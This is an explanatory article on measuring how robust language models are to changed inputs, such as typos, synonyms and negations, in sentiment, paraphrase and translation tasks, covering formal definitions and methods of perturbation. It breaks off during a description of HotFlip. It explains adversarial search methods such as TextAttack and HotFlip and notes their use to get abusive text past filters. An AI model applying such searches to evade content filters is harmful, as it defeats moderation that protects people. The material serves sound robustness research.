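# Measuring the robustness of language models to changed inputs in sentiment, paraphrase and translation tasks

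## The three tasks and what it means to perturb an input

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce an output for any text it receives. It is robust to input perturbation if its output stays correct when someone edits that text. The edit, or perturbation, may be a typing mistake, a synonym, or a rewording of the whole sentence. Most test sets consist of clean prose, but the people who use these systems mistype and phrase things in their own way, so a test score can overstate how well a model will work for them.

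Researchers have measured how robust language models are to changed inputs on tasks including sentiment classification, paraphrase identification and translation. These three tasks differ in how much of the input the answer depends on and in how many answers count as correct.

### The tasks, their data and their scores

Sentiment classification takes a text and returns a label, usually positive or negative. The standard test on short texts is SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains single sentences from film reviews with human judgements of their sentiment. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine English-language tasks, includes SST-2 with 67,000 sentences for training and 1,800 for testing. IMDB contains whole reviews, 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, which Stanford, the host of the data, describes as "highly polar".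 The reviewers clearly liked or disliked the film, so an edit that blurs the tone a little may still leave no doubt about the label. A typo also affects a far smaller share of a full review than of a single sentence.

In paraphrase identification, a model reads two sentences and decides whether they mean the same thing. The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) takes its sentence pairs from online news, and Quora Question Pairs (QQP) takes them from questions posted on the website Quora. QQP has about a hundred times as many training pairs (364,000 against 3,700). In MRPC, 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, compared with 37% in QQP.

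In translation, a model turns a text in one language into a text in another, and many outputs are acceptable. A common test set is FLORES. Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, took 3,001 English sentences from Wikimedia sites and had professionals translate them into 101 languages. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) extended the set to more than 200 languages, and the current version is called FLORES+. Because the same sentences were translated into every language, the set can test any pair of its languages. The translations are not always dependable, however. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, asked native speakers to check the first 50 sentences in four languages. The Japanese checker passed 34 of them, and the checker for Jinghpaw, a language of Myanmar, passed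 one. When the reference translation is wrong, a lower score after a perturbation is poor evidence that the model's translation got worse.

Researchers usually score sentiment by accuracy, the share of items on which the model's output matches the gold answer, meaning the output that the test set counts as correct. For the unbalanced paraphrase sets they also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of true paraphrases to which the model answers yes). F1 helps on QQP, where a program that always answers no has 63% accuracy but an F1 of zero. It helps less on MRPC, where a program that always answers yes has 68% accuracy and an F1 of about 81%. BLEU, the traditional score for translation, measures how many of the short word sequences in a translation also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for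 output that is too short. "Translations" submitted by Taguchi and colleagues that contained only the names from the source sentence and a filler word still scored above zero. Later alternatives to BLEU include chrF and COMET.

*LANTERN* (2026) distinguishes between selecting from a fixed set of answers and generating text freely. Sentiment and paraphrase tasks are the first kind, and translation is the second. When the answers are fixed, the tester can count how often the label is still right after the edit. Scoring free text first requires a reliable way to compare one open-ended text with another, as Wang, Wang and Yang point out in their survey of the field, *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021).

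### One typo in three tasks

Take the sentence "The doctor was kind." and swap the last two letters of its second word.

| Task | Input with the typo | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | The doctro was kind. | positive |
| Paraphrase | The doctro was kind. / The physician was kind. | yes |
| Translation into German | The doctro was kind. | "Der Arzt war freundlich." or "Die Ärztin war nett.", among others |

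In every row, a response is correct if it would have been correct for the clean sentence. The typo is meaning-preserving, which means that a competent reader would still take the text to say the same thing. But the tasks depend on the damaged word to different degrees. A sentiment model could lose "doctro" and still return the right label, because "kind" expresses the sentiment. In the paraphrase task, the answer depends on whether "doctro" and "physician" match. A translation has to render every word, so "Der Doctro war freundlich." is a failure even though the rest of it is fine. There is therefore no reason to expect the typo to reduce performance equally in all three tasks, even when a single model performs them all.

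The translation row also shows why scoring is hard. The English sentence doesn't indicate whether the doctor is a man or a woman, so "Der Arzt" and "Die Ärztin" are both right, as are "freundlich" and "nett". If the reference in the test set is "Der Arzt war freundlich", the faulty output with "Doctro" in it shares three of its four words with the reference, while the correct translation "Die Ärztin war nett" shares only one.

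### From letters to tokens

A reader barely slows down at the misspelling "doctro", but a model can have more trouble, partly because of the form in which it receives text. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a number. The model looks up a vector (a list of values) for each number and computes with those vectors, not with the letters themselves.

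Byte-pair encoding is a common way to build the vocabulary. It starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, and rare strings stay in pieces. A typo usually turns a frequent word into a rare string, so the word is split into several tokens instead of one.

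*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) lists how several tokenisers handle this word. GPT-4o's tokeniser has a single token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while Llama 3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". Swapping two letters thus replaces the word's token with two or three others. An extra letter can have the same effect. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" is one token, but the misspelling "asssembly" becomes "ass" and "sembly", and the second piece is so rare that a model may have had little training on it.

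It is less clear how much of the damage this explains. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that models of the Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4 families were more sensitive to changes in characters than to changes in whole subword tokens, which fits the explanation. Larger models were less sensitive, but still affected. In a more controlled test, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, starting values and data sources, and varied only the tokeniser. They then gave the models simple multiple-choice questions, with and without noise such as typos, scanning errors and missing spaces. On average, the models lost 15% of their original accuracy to noise in English and 21% in the other languages. One of the fourteen worked on single bytes, so a typo could never break a familiar token into unfamiliar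 ones. It still lost 14% in English and 18% in the other languages, only slightly less than the average, so fragmentation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In another of their examples, six of the fourteen models failed a question about the number of days in a week when "week" was replaced with "weak", although both are ordinary words with tokens of their own.

### Where the idea came from

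Concern about small edits began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network labelled correctly, searched for the smallest change to the pixel values that would produce a chosen wrong label, and always found one. People could hardly see the changes, if at all, yet the network labelled every altered picture in one varied set of photographs an ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs adversarial examples. Networks with different settings or training data also mislabelled some of the altered images, so the failures were not just accidents of one training run.

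For comparison, they also added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits. The noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% right. They then used search to find changes roughly a sixteenth as large, and the classifiers under attack got none of the altered digits right. The size of a perturbation is therefore a bad guide to the harm it does. It matters far more whether someone chose the perturbation with that particular model in mind.

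The same distinction holds for text. Noise consists of perturbations that arise without regard to the model under test, either at random or from real writers. An adversarial example is an input perturbed by searching for an edit that makes a particular model fail. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as the product of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Two results illustrate the difference, though they are not strictly comparable because they come from different models and data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) swapped neighbouring letters in randomly chosen words of film reviews, and the accuracy of BERT, a widely used model of the time, fell from 92.2% to 78.3%. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation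 page for TextAttack, a software library that automates such searches, reports an attack on an older kind of sentiment classifier. The classifier was right on 157 of 200 film reviews before the attack, and the search found character edits that made it wrong on 128 of those 157.

Moradi and Samwald object to adversarial tests because worst cases seldom occur in practice. This is a fair point about frequency, since the 128 failures don't show how often the classifier would fail on ordinary typing. The objection is weaker when someone has a motive to look for the worst case, such as a person who wants to get an abusive message past a filter. Adversarial tests show that someone who searches for a failure can find one. Noise tests estimate how often a model fails on a given kind of edit, and they are useful only to the extent that the noise resembles what people type.

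A pixel can change by an amount too small to see, but any change to a letter produces a different letter. According to TextAttack's page, two texts that are truly indistinguishable are the same text. Searching for an effective change is also harder in text, because methods that adjust an image in tiny steps have no direct counterpart when every step replaces a whole symbol. Researchers therefore use two substitutes for invisibility. Some attacks change only a few characters so that the text looks nearly the same, while others replace words or rephrase and aim to keep the meaning the same. With either kind, the old gold answer may no longer be correct, which is rarely a concern with an imperceptible change to a photograph.

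The least visible edits change the stored characters while leaving the text looking almost the same. A Cyrillic "о" looks like a Latin "o" but has a different code, and some characters have no width. Altıntaş and colleagues found that look-alike letters lowered their models' accuracy by 11% on average in English. Zero-width characters lowered it by 24% in Farsi but had no effect in Chinese. However, Farsi spelling uses such characters, and a misplaced one can change how the letters join, so the edit is not always invisible in Farsi.

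### The input and the instruction around it

The systems under test have changed a lot since this work began. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) traces tests of misspelling from early neural networks through models like BERT to general language models, and rates GPT-4 the most resilient of the general models, close to human readers. In earlier work, Moradi and Samwald trained a separate copy of each model for each task. A sentiment classifier trained this way receives only a review and can return only one of its labels. A general model can perform all three tasks, so the user has to tell it in words which one to do.

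The instruction given to the model can therefore be perturbed too. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) write the model's input as [P, x], where P is the instruction, or prompt, and x is the sample, the text to classify or translate. The typo is in x in "Is this sentence positive or negative? The doctro was kind." and in P in "Is this sentence postive or negative? The doctor was kind." A typo in P accompanies every sample in the test set, so it can spoil every answer instead of just one. Zhu and colleagues perturbed P and left x clean, for sentiment on SST-2, for paraphrase on QQP and MRPC, and for translation on two other test sets. They present the perturbed instructions as approximating ordinary users' mistakes. But they made many of the edits with attack algorithms that search for failures, and an instruction found that way is adversarial even if a user might have typed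 it.

Studies of "prompt robustness" therefore do not all measure the same thing. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve studies, including itself. It classifies eight as perturbing instructions and five as making word-level edits, with only two doing both.

Typos still lower the performance of large, recent models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models with realistic keyboard slips and found noticeable drops in small and large models alike. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and the August 2025 version of GPT-5, the latter at its minimal reasoning setting, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most damaging word-level edit, a category that includes typos and stray spaces, lowered their scores by an average of 6.5 and 9.3 percentage points respectively. Those benchmarks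 test knowledge and reasoning, where a single garbled term can hide what the question is about. A film review usually offers several clues to its sentiment, so the same models' scores might well drop less there.

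## Formal definitions of robustness for text

Romanou and colleagues measured the losses for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 as differences in average accuracy before and after an edit. Robustness can also be defined by how a model performs on the single worst edit, or at every point in a region around the input. A model can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. The four-word film review "the movie was good", whose gold answer is positive, can illustrate the differences.

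### Accuracy on changed data

The survey by Wang and colleagues contains the broadest definition. A model f learns from pairs of an input x and a gold answer y that come from some source of data, or distribution, D. The tester then takes new pairs (x′, y′) from a different distribution D′ and measures

robust accuracy = probability that f(x′) = y′, for pairs (x′, y′) from D′

If D′ consists of reviews with swapped letters, it might contain the input "the moive was good" with the label "positive". D′ can also consist of unaltered text, such as reviews in another dialect or from another website.

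Nearly every robustness score for classification fits this definition, because the definition does not specify D′. For the same reason, a score means little without a description of D′. A robust accuracy of 85% on text with swapped letters measures something different from a robust accuracy of 85% on reworded sentences. Robust accuracy also does not show how much accuracy the model lost, since its original accuracy may have been 86% or 97%.

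### Every point near the input

Research on images supplied a stricter definition, which La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, call local continuous robustness. A model turns each word of the review into a vector. Placed end to end, the four vectors form one long list of numbers, x, which is a point in a space of many dimensions. The model is robust at that point if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

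Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two points, and ε is a small number that the tester chooses. The points within ε of x form a "ball" whose shape depends on how the tester measures distance. If distance means the largest change in any single number, every number in the four word vectors can change by up to ε at once, and the ball is a box. With ordinary straight-line distance, ε limits the combined change to all four vectors, so the further the vector for "good" moves, the less the vector for "movie" can move.

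The formula compares the model's output on the changed text with its output on the original text, not with the gold answer. A program that returns "positive" for every text is therefore perfectly robust by this definition. The definition is useful only alongside a check that the original output was right.

A bigger difficulty is that almost none of the points in the ball are texts. A vocabulary is finite, and most points near the vector for "good" belong to no word at all. Local discrete robustness keeps the same condition and applies it only to real words. With V for the vocabulary, E(V) for the set of its word vectors and l for the number of words in the text, the condition becomes

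f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that lies both in the ball and in E(V)^l

Suppose the input is "the movie was good", and the definition allows "film" to replace "movie" and "nice" to replace "good". The texts to check then include "the film was good", "the movie was nice" and, if the distance limit allows both changes at once, "the film was nice".

Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, because the real texts in the ball are a subset of its points. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, suppose word vectors are single numbers, with "good" at 1.0 and "nice" at 1.2, and ε is 0.3. A model returns "positive" everywhere within ε of "good" except between 1.05 and 1.15, where no word lies. It gives the same output for both words, so it is robust in the discrete sense, but it fails the continuous definition because its output changes in that gap.

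The continuous definition remains in use because it makes proofs easier. If each word in a 25-word review had five permitted forms, counting the original, there would be 5^25 texts to check, or about 300 quadrillion. Interval bound propagation avoids checking them one by one by computing outer limits on a network's outputs for a whole box of inputs at once. However, a failure at a meaningless point in the box can block the proof for all the meaningful points nearby.

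A successful proof can also tell us little if the region it covers contains no other sentences. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) use one vector per sentence instead of one per word. They found that small balls are easier to verify but less likely to contain any other sentence. They call the mismatch between regions of the space and actual sentences the embedding gap. To address it, they write perturbed versions of a sentence, find their vectors, and enclose those vectors in a box rotated to fit. These boxes were both easier to verify and more likely to contain new rewordings than balls were. However, a box can still contain a sentence with a different meaning. In one of their examples, a language model was asked to rephrase a user's question about whether the user is talking to a human. It produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?",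 which is a different question. If that sentence fell inside the box, the proof would guarantee the wrong answer to it.

### When "bad" lies next to "good"

Word vectors usually come from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites occur in much the same contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which lead standard methods to put "hot" and "cold" close together. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that the same can happen with "good" and "bad".

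If the allowed changes include replacing "good" with "bad", the ball around "the movie was good" contains "the movie was bad", and both definitions require the output "positive" for both sentences. A classifier that labels every review correctly is therefore not robust by this standard, and training a model to meet it could make the model worse at its task.

One response is to move the vectors. The method in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) pushes antonyms apart, though it relies on existing lists of which words are antonyms. Another is to change the definition. *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (2021) deals with programs that translate a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning. It starts from a set B(x) of permitted perturbations and keeps only those for which an ideal parser, o, would still return the original answer y:

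S(x, y) = the texts x′ in B(x) for which o(x′) = y

A robust parser returns y for everything in S. Applying this definition to film reviews would remove "the movie was bad" from the test, so a correct classifier would no longer fail. But the test would also no longer measure whether a classifier responds to the word "bad".

Removing antonyms from the ball also doesn't add the paraphrases it excludes. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska give the example of "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses much the same opinion as "the movie was good". Swapping words one for one can't turn four words into three, so robustness inside the ball doesn't show how a model handles the shorter phrase.

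### Outputs that should stay and outputs that should change

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give the two ways of going wrong separate names. Let O(x) be the true answer for any text x, and take an input that the model gets right. A perturbed version x′ is

- a fickle adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ f(x) although O(x′) = O(x)
- an obstinate adversarial example if f(x′) = f(x) although O(x′) ≠ O(x)

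Suppose a classifier correctly labels "the movie was good" as positive. It is fickle if it labels "the film was good" as negative, and obstinate if it still labels "the movie was bad" as positive. A program that always returns "positive" is never fickle, but it fails whenever the correct answer changes to negative. Wang and colleagues recommend testing for both failures. They also distinguish edits that change the correct answer from edits that change the meaning. Adding "The cinema was full." to the review changes its meaning but not its sentiment, so the output should stay the same.

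Reducing one kind of failure can increase the other. Chen and colleagues trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and randomly replaced words with synonyms during training. The attack success rate for synonym swaps fell from 37% to 11%. For antonym swaps, where an attack succeeds if the output stays the same, it rose from 57% to 63%. With RoBERTa, a similar model, the antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%. They argue that a harmless synonym's vector can be further from the original than an antonym's, so a model trained to ignore everything within a certain distance learns to ignore some antonyms too.

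The conflict isn't inevitable. Another method of adversarial training in the same comparison cut BERT's synonym rate to 22% and left its antonym rate at 57%. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT to keep synonym versions close to the original and antonym versions far from it, the synonym rate was 26% and the antonym rate was 34%. All the antonym rates are somewhat too high, because they include cases where swapping in an antonym doesn't change the correct answer and the model is right to keep its output.

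### Semantic robustness

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose semantic robustness, which replaces the ball with a linguistic rule. The model must maintain its performance on the texts that the rule produces, whether or not the rule changes the gold answer.

The definition begins with an oracle, an imaginary solver that gives the correct answer for every text that belongs to the task and rejects all others. For film reviews, the oracle returns "negative" for "the movie was not good" and rejects a risotto recipe, because it expresses no opinion of a film.

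A linguistic rule R takes a text s and a task T and returns a set S′ of new texts, all of which the oracle must accept. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's main example is shallow negation, which reverses the sentiment exactly once. This rule can turn "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" or "it is false that the movie is good". It can't produce "it is false that the movie wasn't good", which contains two negations.

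Finally, let p be the model's performance on the task, p′ its performance on the generated texts, and τ (tau) the loss that the tester is willing to accept. The model is semantically robust for s and R if

average of p′ over S′ ≥ p − τ

Say a classifier has an accuracy of 0.90 on ordinary reviews and gets two of the three negated texts right, an average of 0.67. It fails if τ is 0.10, since it needs 0.80, but passes if τ is 0.25. The model is robust to the rule on the whole task if it passes for every text in a test set.

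Under La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's definition, "The movie was bad" is a legitimate test item whose gold answer is negative, so a classifier is correct to change its output. The generated texts can be any length. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska treat discrete robustness as a special case of their definition, because replacing words with their neighbours in the ball is one possible rule for generating texts. Continuous robustness is not a special case, because no rule of language produces points that aren't words.

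La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also define "bounded invariance", under which average performance may neither fall nor rise by more than τ. Any model that meets this condition is also semantically robust, because semantic robustness limits only the fall. As the inequalities stand, semantic robustness is therefore the weaker notion, although La Malfa and Kwiatkowska describe it as the stronger one. They also put p on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, but their experiments use plain accuracy. With two equally common labels, an accuracy of 0.90 is 0.80 on that scale and every gap between two accuracies doubles, so a value of τ can be interpreted only if the tester states the scale.

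### Average, worst case and probability

Semantic robustness and robust accuracy are both averages, while the definitions that use a ball require every point in it to pass. Choosing between an average and a worst case can affect the result more than choosing which edits to test. Suppose two models are tested on 100 reviews, each with 100 rewordings. Model A fails on two rewordings of every review. Model B fails on all the rewordings of two reviews and on none of the others. Both have an average accuracy of 98%. In the worst case, where a review counts only if the model gets all its rewordings right, model A scores 0% and model B scores 98%. Someone searching for a rewording that causes a failure could find one for every review with model A, but for only two reviews with model B.

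A third kind of definition sets a limit on how often failures may occur. A model passes for an input x if

probability that f(x′) ≠ y′, for a random perturbation x′ of x, is at most ρ

With ρ (rho) at 5%, model A passes for all 100 reviews and model B for 98. With ρ at 1%, model A passes for none. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) argues for this compromise because worst-case guarantees lower accuracy on ordinary inputs and can require an arbitrarily large amount of training data. For some classes of problem, even a very small ρ removes nearly all of these drawbacks.

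Sampling can estimate the probability that a random perturbation causes a failure, without access to the model's internals. If 1,000 random perturbations of a text cause no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) applies to language models a sampling method that its developers had tried only on image classifiers. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, also offer guarantees against random changes to a prompt. Such guarantees hold only for the distribution the samples came from, so they don't cover an attacker who chooses edits deliberately.

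Later work has not settled on a general definition. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as maintaining performance, consistency and reliability however users phrase their questions. Its formula adds the model's error on the original input, its error on the perturbed input and a penalty for the difference between the two. It takes the perturbation that maximizes this sum, then selects the model settings that minimize that maximum. Like semantic robustness, this definition allows for edits that change the gold answer, but it uses the worst case. Because the formula produces model settings, it describes the model one would like to train and doesn't score an existing one.

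### The experiments of 2021

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested whether classifiers that do well on ordinary reviews are also semantically robust. They trained 20 networks of each of four types on SST-2: fully connected networks, convolutional networks (which look for short word patterns), LSTMs (which process words in order) and self-attention networks. All were very small even for the time, with three layers and about 40,000 parameters. Every type reached an accuracy of about 0.90 on the SST-2 test set.

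The networks then classified sentences made from templates with known labels, such as "This horror movie is not very boring", which counts as positive. On these negated sentences, the fully connected and convolutional networks scored 0.40, and the LSTMs and self-attention networks scored 0.48. Scores on sentences with mixed sentiment or sarcasm ranged from 0.47 to 0.56.

A score of 0.40 on a two-way choice suggests that many of the networks relied on the word "boring" and ignored the "not". In *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) report a consistent finding for sentences containing a negation. The negation had no bearing on the words that carried the sentiment in 80% of the sentences that classifiers got right, but in only 25% of those they got wrong. The classifiers had apparently learned to treat "not" as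 usually irrelevant to the sentiment.

BERT, which was pretrained on a large body of general text before being trained on reviews, also scored 0.90 on SST-2 but did much better on the templates, scoring 0.79 on negation, 0.70 on mixed sentiment and about 0.85 on sarcasm. These figures come from a single BERT model, so we don't know how much they would vary. A very deep LSTM without this pretraining matched BERT on SST-2 but scored only 0.58 on negation. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that pretraining matters much more than depth.

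To check their templates, they also ran BERT on real sentences from a collection by Barnes and colleagues. It scored 0.86 on negation, 0.60 on mixed sentiment and 0.71 on sarcasm. The negation score is surprising because the collection consists of 836 sentences that four earlier classifiers, including a BERT model, had all got wrong. Those classifiers had to choose among three to five labels, such as "neutral" and "strong positive", which probably explains much of the difference.

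Adding examples of negation to the training data raised the LSTMs' score on the templates from 0.48 to 0.64 and the self-attention networks' score from 0.48 to 0.60. The other two types didn't improve significantly. The gains appeared when La Malfa and Kwiatkowska gave the added sentences a certain weight, but not at a lower or higher one. Adding sarcastic examples in the same way lowered the LSTMs' score on sarcasm from 0.56 to 0.48.

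The most direct test of the older definitions used networks trained with interval bound propagation to be robust inside a ball. Average accuracy on the templates was as follows.

| Network and type of sentence | Ordinary training | Robust training, ε = 0.001 | Robust training, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, negation | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Fully connected, mixed sentiment | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
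| Fully connected, sarcasm | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Convolutional, negation | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Convolutional, mixed sentiment | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Convolutional, sarcasm | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's description of the robust networks as comparable to the ordinary ones or worse is mostly right, but robust training brought the convolutional networks a statistically significant gain on negation at both values of ε. Their scores rose from well below one half to about one half, and a little of that gain may be chance, because another batch of 20 ordinary convolutional networks scored 0.40 instead of 0.38. The apparent gain on sarcasm at the smaller ε is much less certain, because the scores of the individual networks had a standard deviation of 0.40. On the real sentences from Barnes and colleagues, the robust networks also had a few higher averages, but none of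 these gains was significant.

The balls in this experiment were also very small. The larger ε was about 0.3% of the diameter of the space of word vectors, so many balls probably contained only the original word. The results show that this kind of training doesn't teach a small network to handle negation, but they are weaker evidence about training with balls or word lists large enough to include synonyms.

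### How well the proposal holds up

The oracle is an idealisation, so every actual test needs a substitute. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska used templates whose labels they knew in advance, so their test covers only sentences that somebody thought to write. The templates also aren't perturbed versions of SST-2 reviews, so they compared averages on two separate sets of texts and didn't check whether the definition holds for each review.

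Some texts may have no correct answer for an oracle to give. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) found that recent models agreed with the gold answer on 92% to 95% of sentences from film reviews. Most of the disagreements involved sentences with both praise and criticism. For example, the gold answer for "light, cute and forgettable" is "positive", but the model GLM-5.1 called it negative. The gold answers in that test set come from the reviewer's verdict on the whole film, so a sensible label for the sentence can still be marked wrong. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska left out sentences whose overall sentiment was unclear to a human, which makes the oracle more plausible but removes the hardest cases from the test.

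Averaging over generated texts can also hide consistent failures. Suppose a negation rule produces 20 phrasings, and a model always fails on one and succeeds on the rest. Its average is 0.95, which passes easily, but everyone who uses the failing phrasing gets a wrong answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports dramatically different accuracy on the same content depending on whether a prefix or the word "not" expressed the negation. A score for "robustness to negation" therefore depends on the mix of phrasings, and separate scores for each phrasing would be more informative.

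Results from networks of 40,000 parameters don't show how current models behave, and the move from those networks to BERT already suggested that failures on simple negated reviews would become less common. Mixed sentiment still causes errors. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on French product reviews. Each model classified 99% of the negative reviews correctly but only 92% to 94% of the positive ones. Between 67% and 79% of the misclassified positive reviews contained a word such as "mais" (but) or "malheureusement" (unfortunately), typically where a satisfied customer mentioned a specific fault. The sample is small, with 14 to 21 such errors per model, and the models showed no significant imbalance in accuracy between positive and negative Japanese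 reviews.

Negation remains a problem in other tasks. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that a model had answered correctly and counted how often its answer stayed the same. For example, a model might still answer "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 40%. These are obstinate failures, and among the open models they were more common when the model had been more confident in its original answer. However, people rarely ask such questions, and a model may treat the "not" as a mistake. The result shows that models can miss a negation, but it doesn't show how often they would misjudge "the movie was not good".

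La Malfa and Kwiatkowska only sketch how to extend their definition beyond sentiment. The same measurement applies to inference between sentences and to reading comprehension with a fixed set of answers, because both are classification tasks. For open question answering, they suggest comparing how unexpected the answer is with and without the linguistic phenomenon in the question. Their sketch doesn't include paraphrase identification, but the definition would fit that task as long as the rule specifies which sentence it changes. Negating one sentence in the pair "the movie was good" and "the film was good" changes the gold answer from yes to no, while negating both leaves it at yes.

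The sketch also leaves out translation, which is harder to add. Negating "the movie was good" changes the correct German output from "Der Film war gut" to "Der Film war nicht gut", so every text the rule generates needs a new reference translation. Word overlap would be a poor measure here too, since a translation that leaves out "nicht" still shares four of the five words in the reference.

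## How perturbed test inputs are made

Each of these definitions requires perturbed texts. A tester can choose edits at random, search for edits that make a model fail, apply rules or templates, or ask people to write them. These methods differ in the knowledge of the model and the resources they require, and each misses failures that another would find.

### Random noise

The simplest method is to edit the text at a random place. Moradi and Samwald used most of the common edits when they tested BERT and three similar models. At the character level, they inserted, deleted or doubled a letter, swapped two adjacent letters, replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, changed the case, or replaced a word with a misspelling from a list on Wikipedia. At the word level, they deleted or repeated a word, reordered a few neighbouring words, substituted a synonym from the lexical database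 WordNet, changed a verb's tense or number, or added or removed a negation.

Making these perturbations requires no knowledge of the model, and the same perturbed test set can be used on any number of models. Typos take almost no effort to make. Deleted words, synonyms and negations can change the correct answer, so Moradi and Samwald checked the texts with these changes by hand, which took about a minute per text.

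Most kinds of single-character edit lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 92.2% to between 75% and 78%. Replacing a word with a synonym lowered it to 67.5%, using a misspelling from the Wikipedia list to 62.0%, and repeating a word to 87.6%. The result for the listed misspellings is surprising, because BERT's pretraining text probably contained many of them, and Moradi and Samwald don't explain it. They also describe the data as having five labels, although 92% is close to what La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's BERT scored with two. The figures are therefore more reliable for comparing edits than as absolute levels of accuracy.

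The amount of noise matters as well as its type. Moradi and Samwald set a maximum number of edits per text. With one character edit, BERT lost 17.4 points on average, and with up to four it lost 21.3. BERT still scored 71% with up to four edits, whereas four edits would have reduced its accuracy to about 40% if each had the same independent chance of spoiling a correct answer. BERT seems to misclassify some reviews after a single typo but still classify others correctly after several.

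Other researchers set a noise rate, but some apply it to characters and others to tokens. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, gave each character a fixed probability of being replaced. At 5%, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of at least one change, and at 30% it has an 83% chance. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, selected tokens at a given rate and changed one letter in each. At 5%, this method would damage about one word in twenty, compared with nearly one in four when the rate applies to characters.

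A random number generator chooses the edits, and its starting number, the seed, determines all of them. Another tester who uses the same code and seed gets the same edits, while a new seed gives a different test set with the same amount of noise. In "the movie was good", a typo in "good" might change the model's answer where a typo in "the" would not, so the result for a single review is partly luck. The average failure rate over many reviews varies less. If random edits cause failures in 20% of cases, the standard deviation of the measured rate between seeds is at most 2.8 percentage points for 200 reviews and 1.3 for 1,000.

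Moradi and Samwald used 200 texts for each of their hand-checked edits, so a gap of two or three points between those edits means little. They trained each model five times and found no significant differences, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary with a different random set of edits. Chan and colleagues didn't measure variation between perturbation seeds either.

Random noise often misses rare failures. A 20-word review might have 100 letters, each of which could be replaced with any of 25 others. If only one of these 2,500 replacements makes the model fail, a random replacement has a 1 in 2,500 chance of finding it. Uniformly random letters also don't resemble human errors, so tools such as MulTypo imitate the typing mistakes people make on real keyboards.

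### Searching with the gradient

A search uses feedback from the model to choose each edit. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient of the model's loss. The loss, J, measures how badly the output fits the gold answer, and the gradient shows how J would respond to a slight change in each number of the input.

HotFlip represents each character as a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the symbol present is 1 and the others are 0. Changing the letter a to the letter b lowers the first letter's entry from 1 to 0 and raises the second's from 0 to 1, so

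estimated rise in loss = ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

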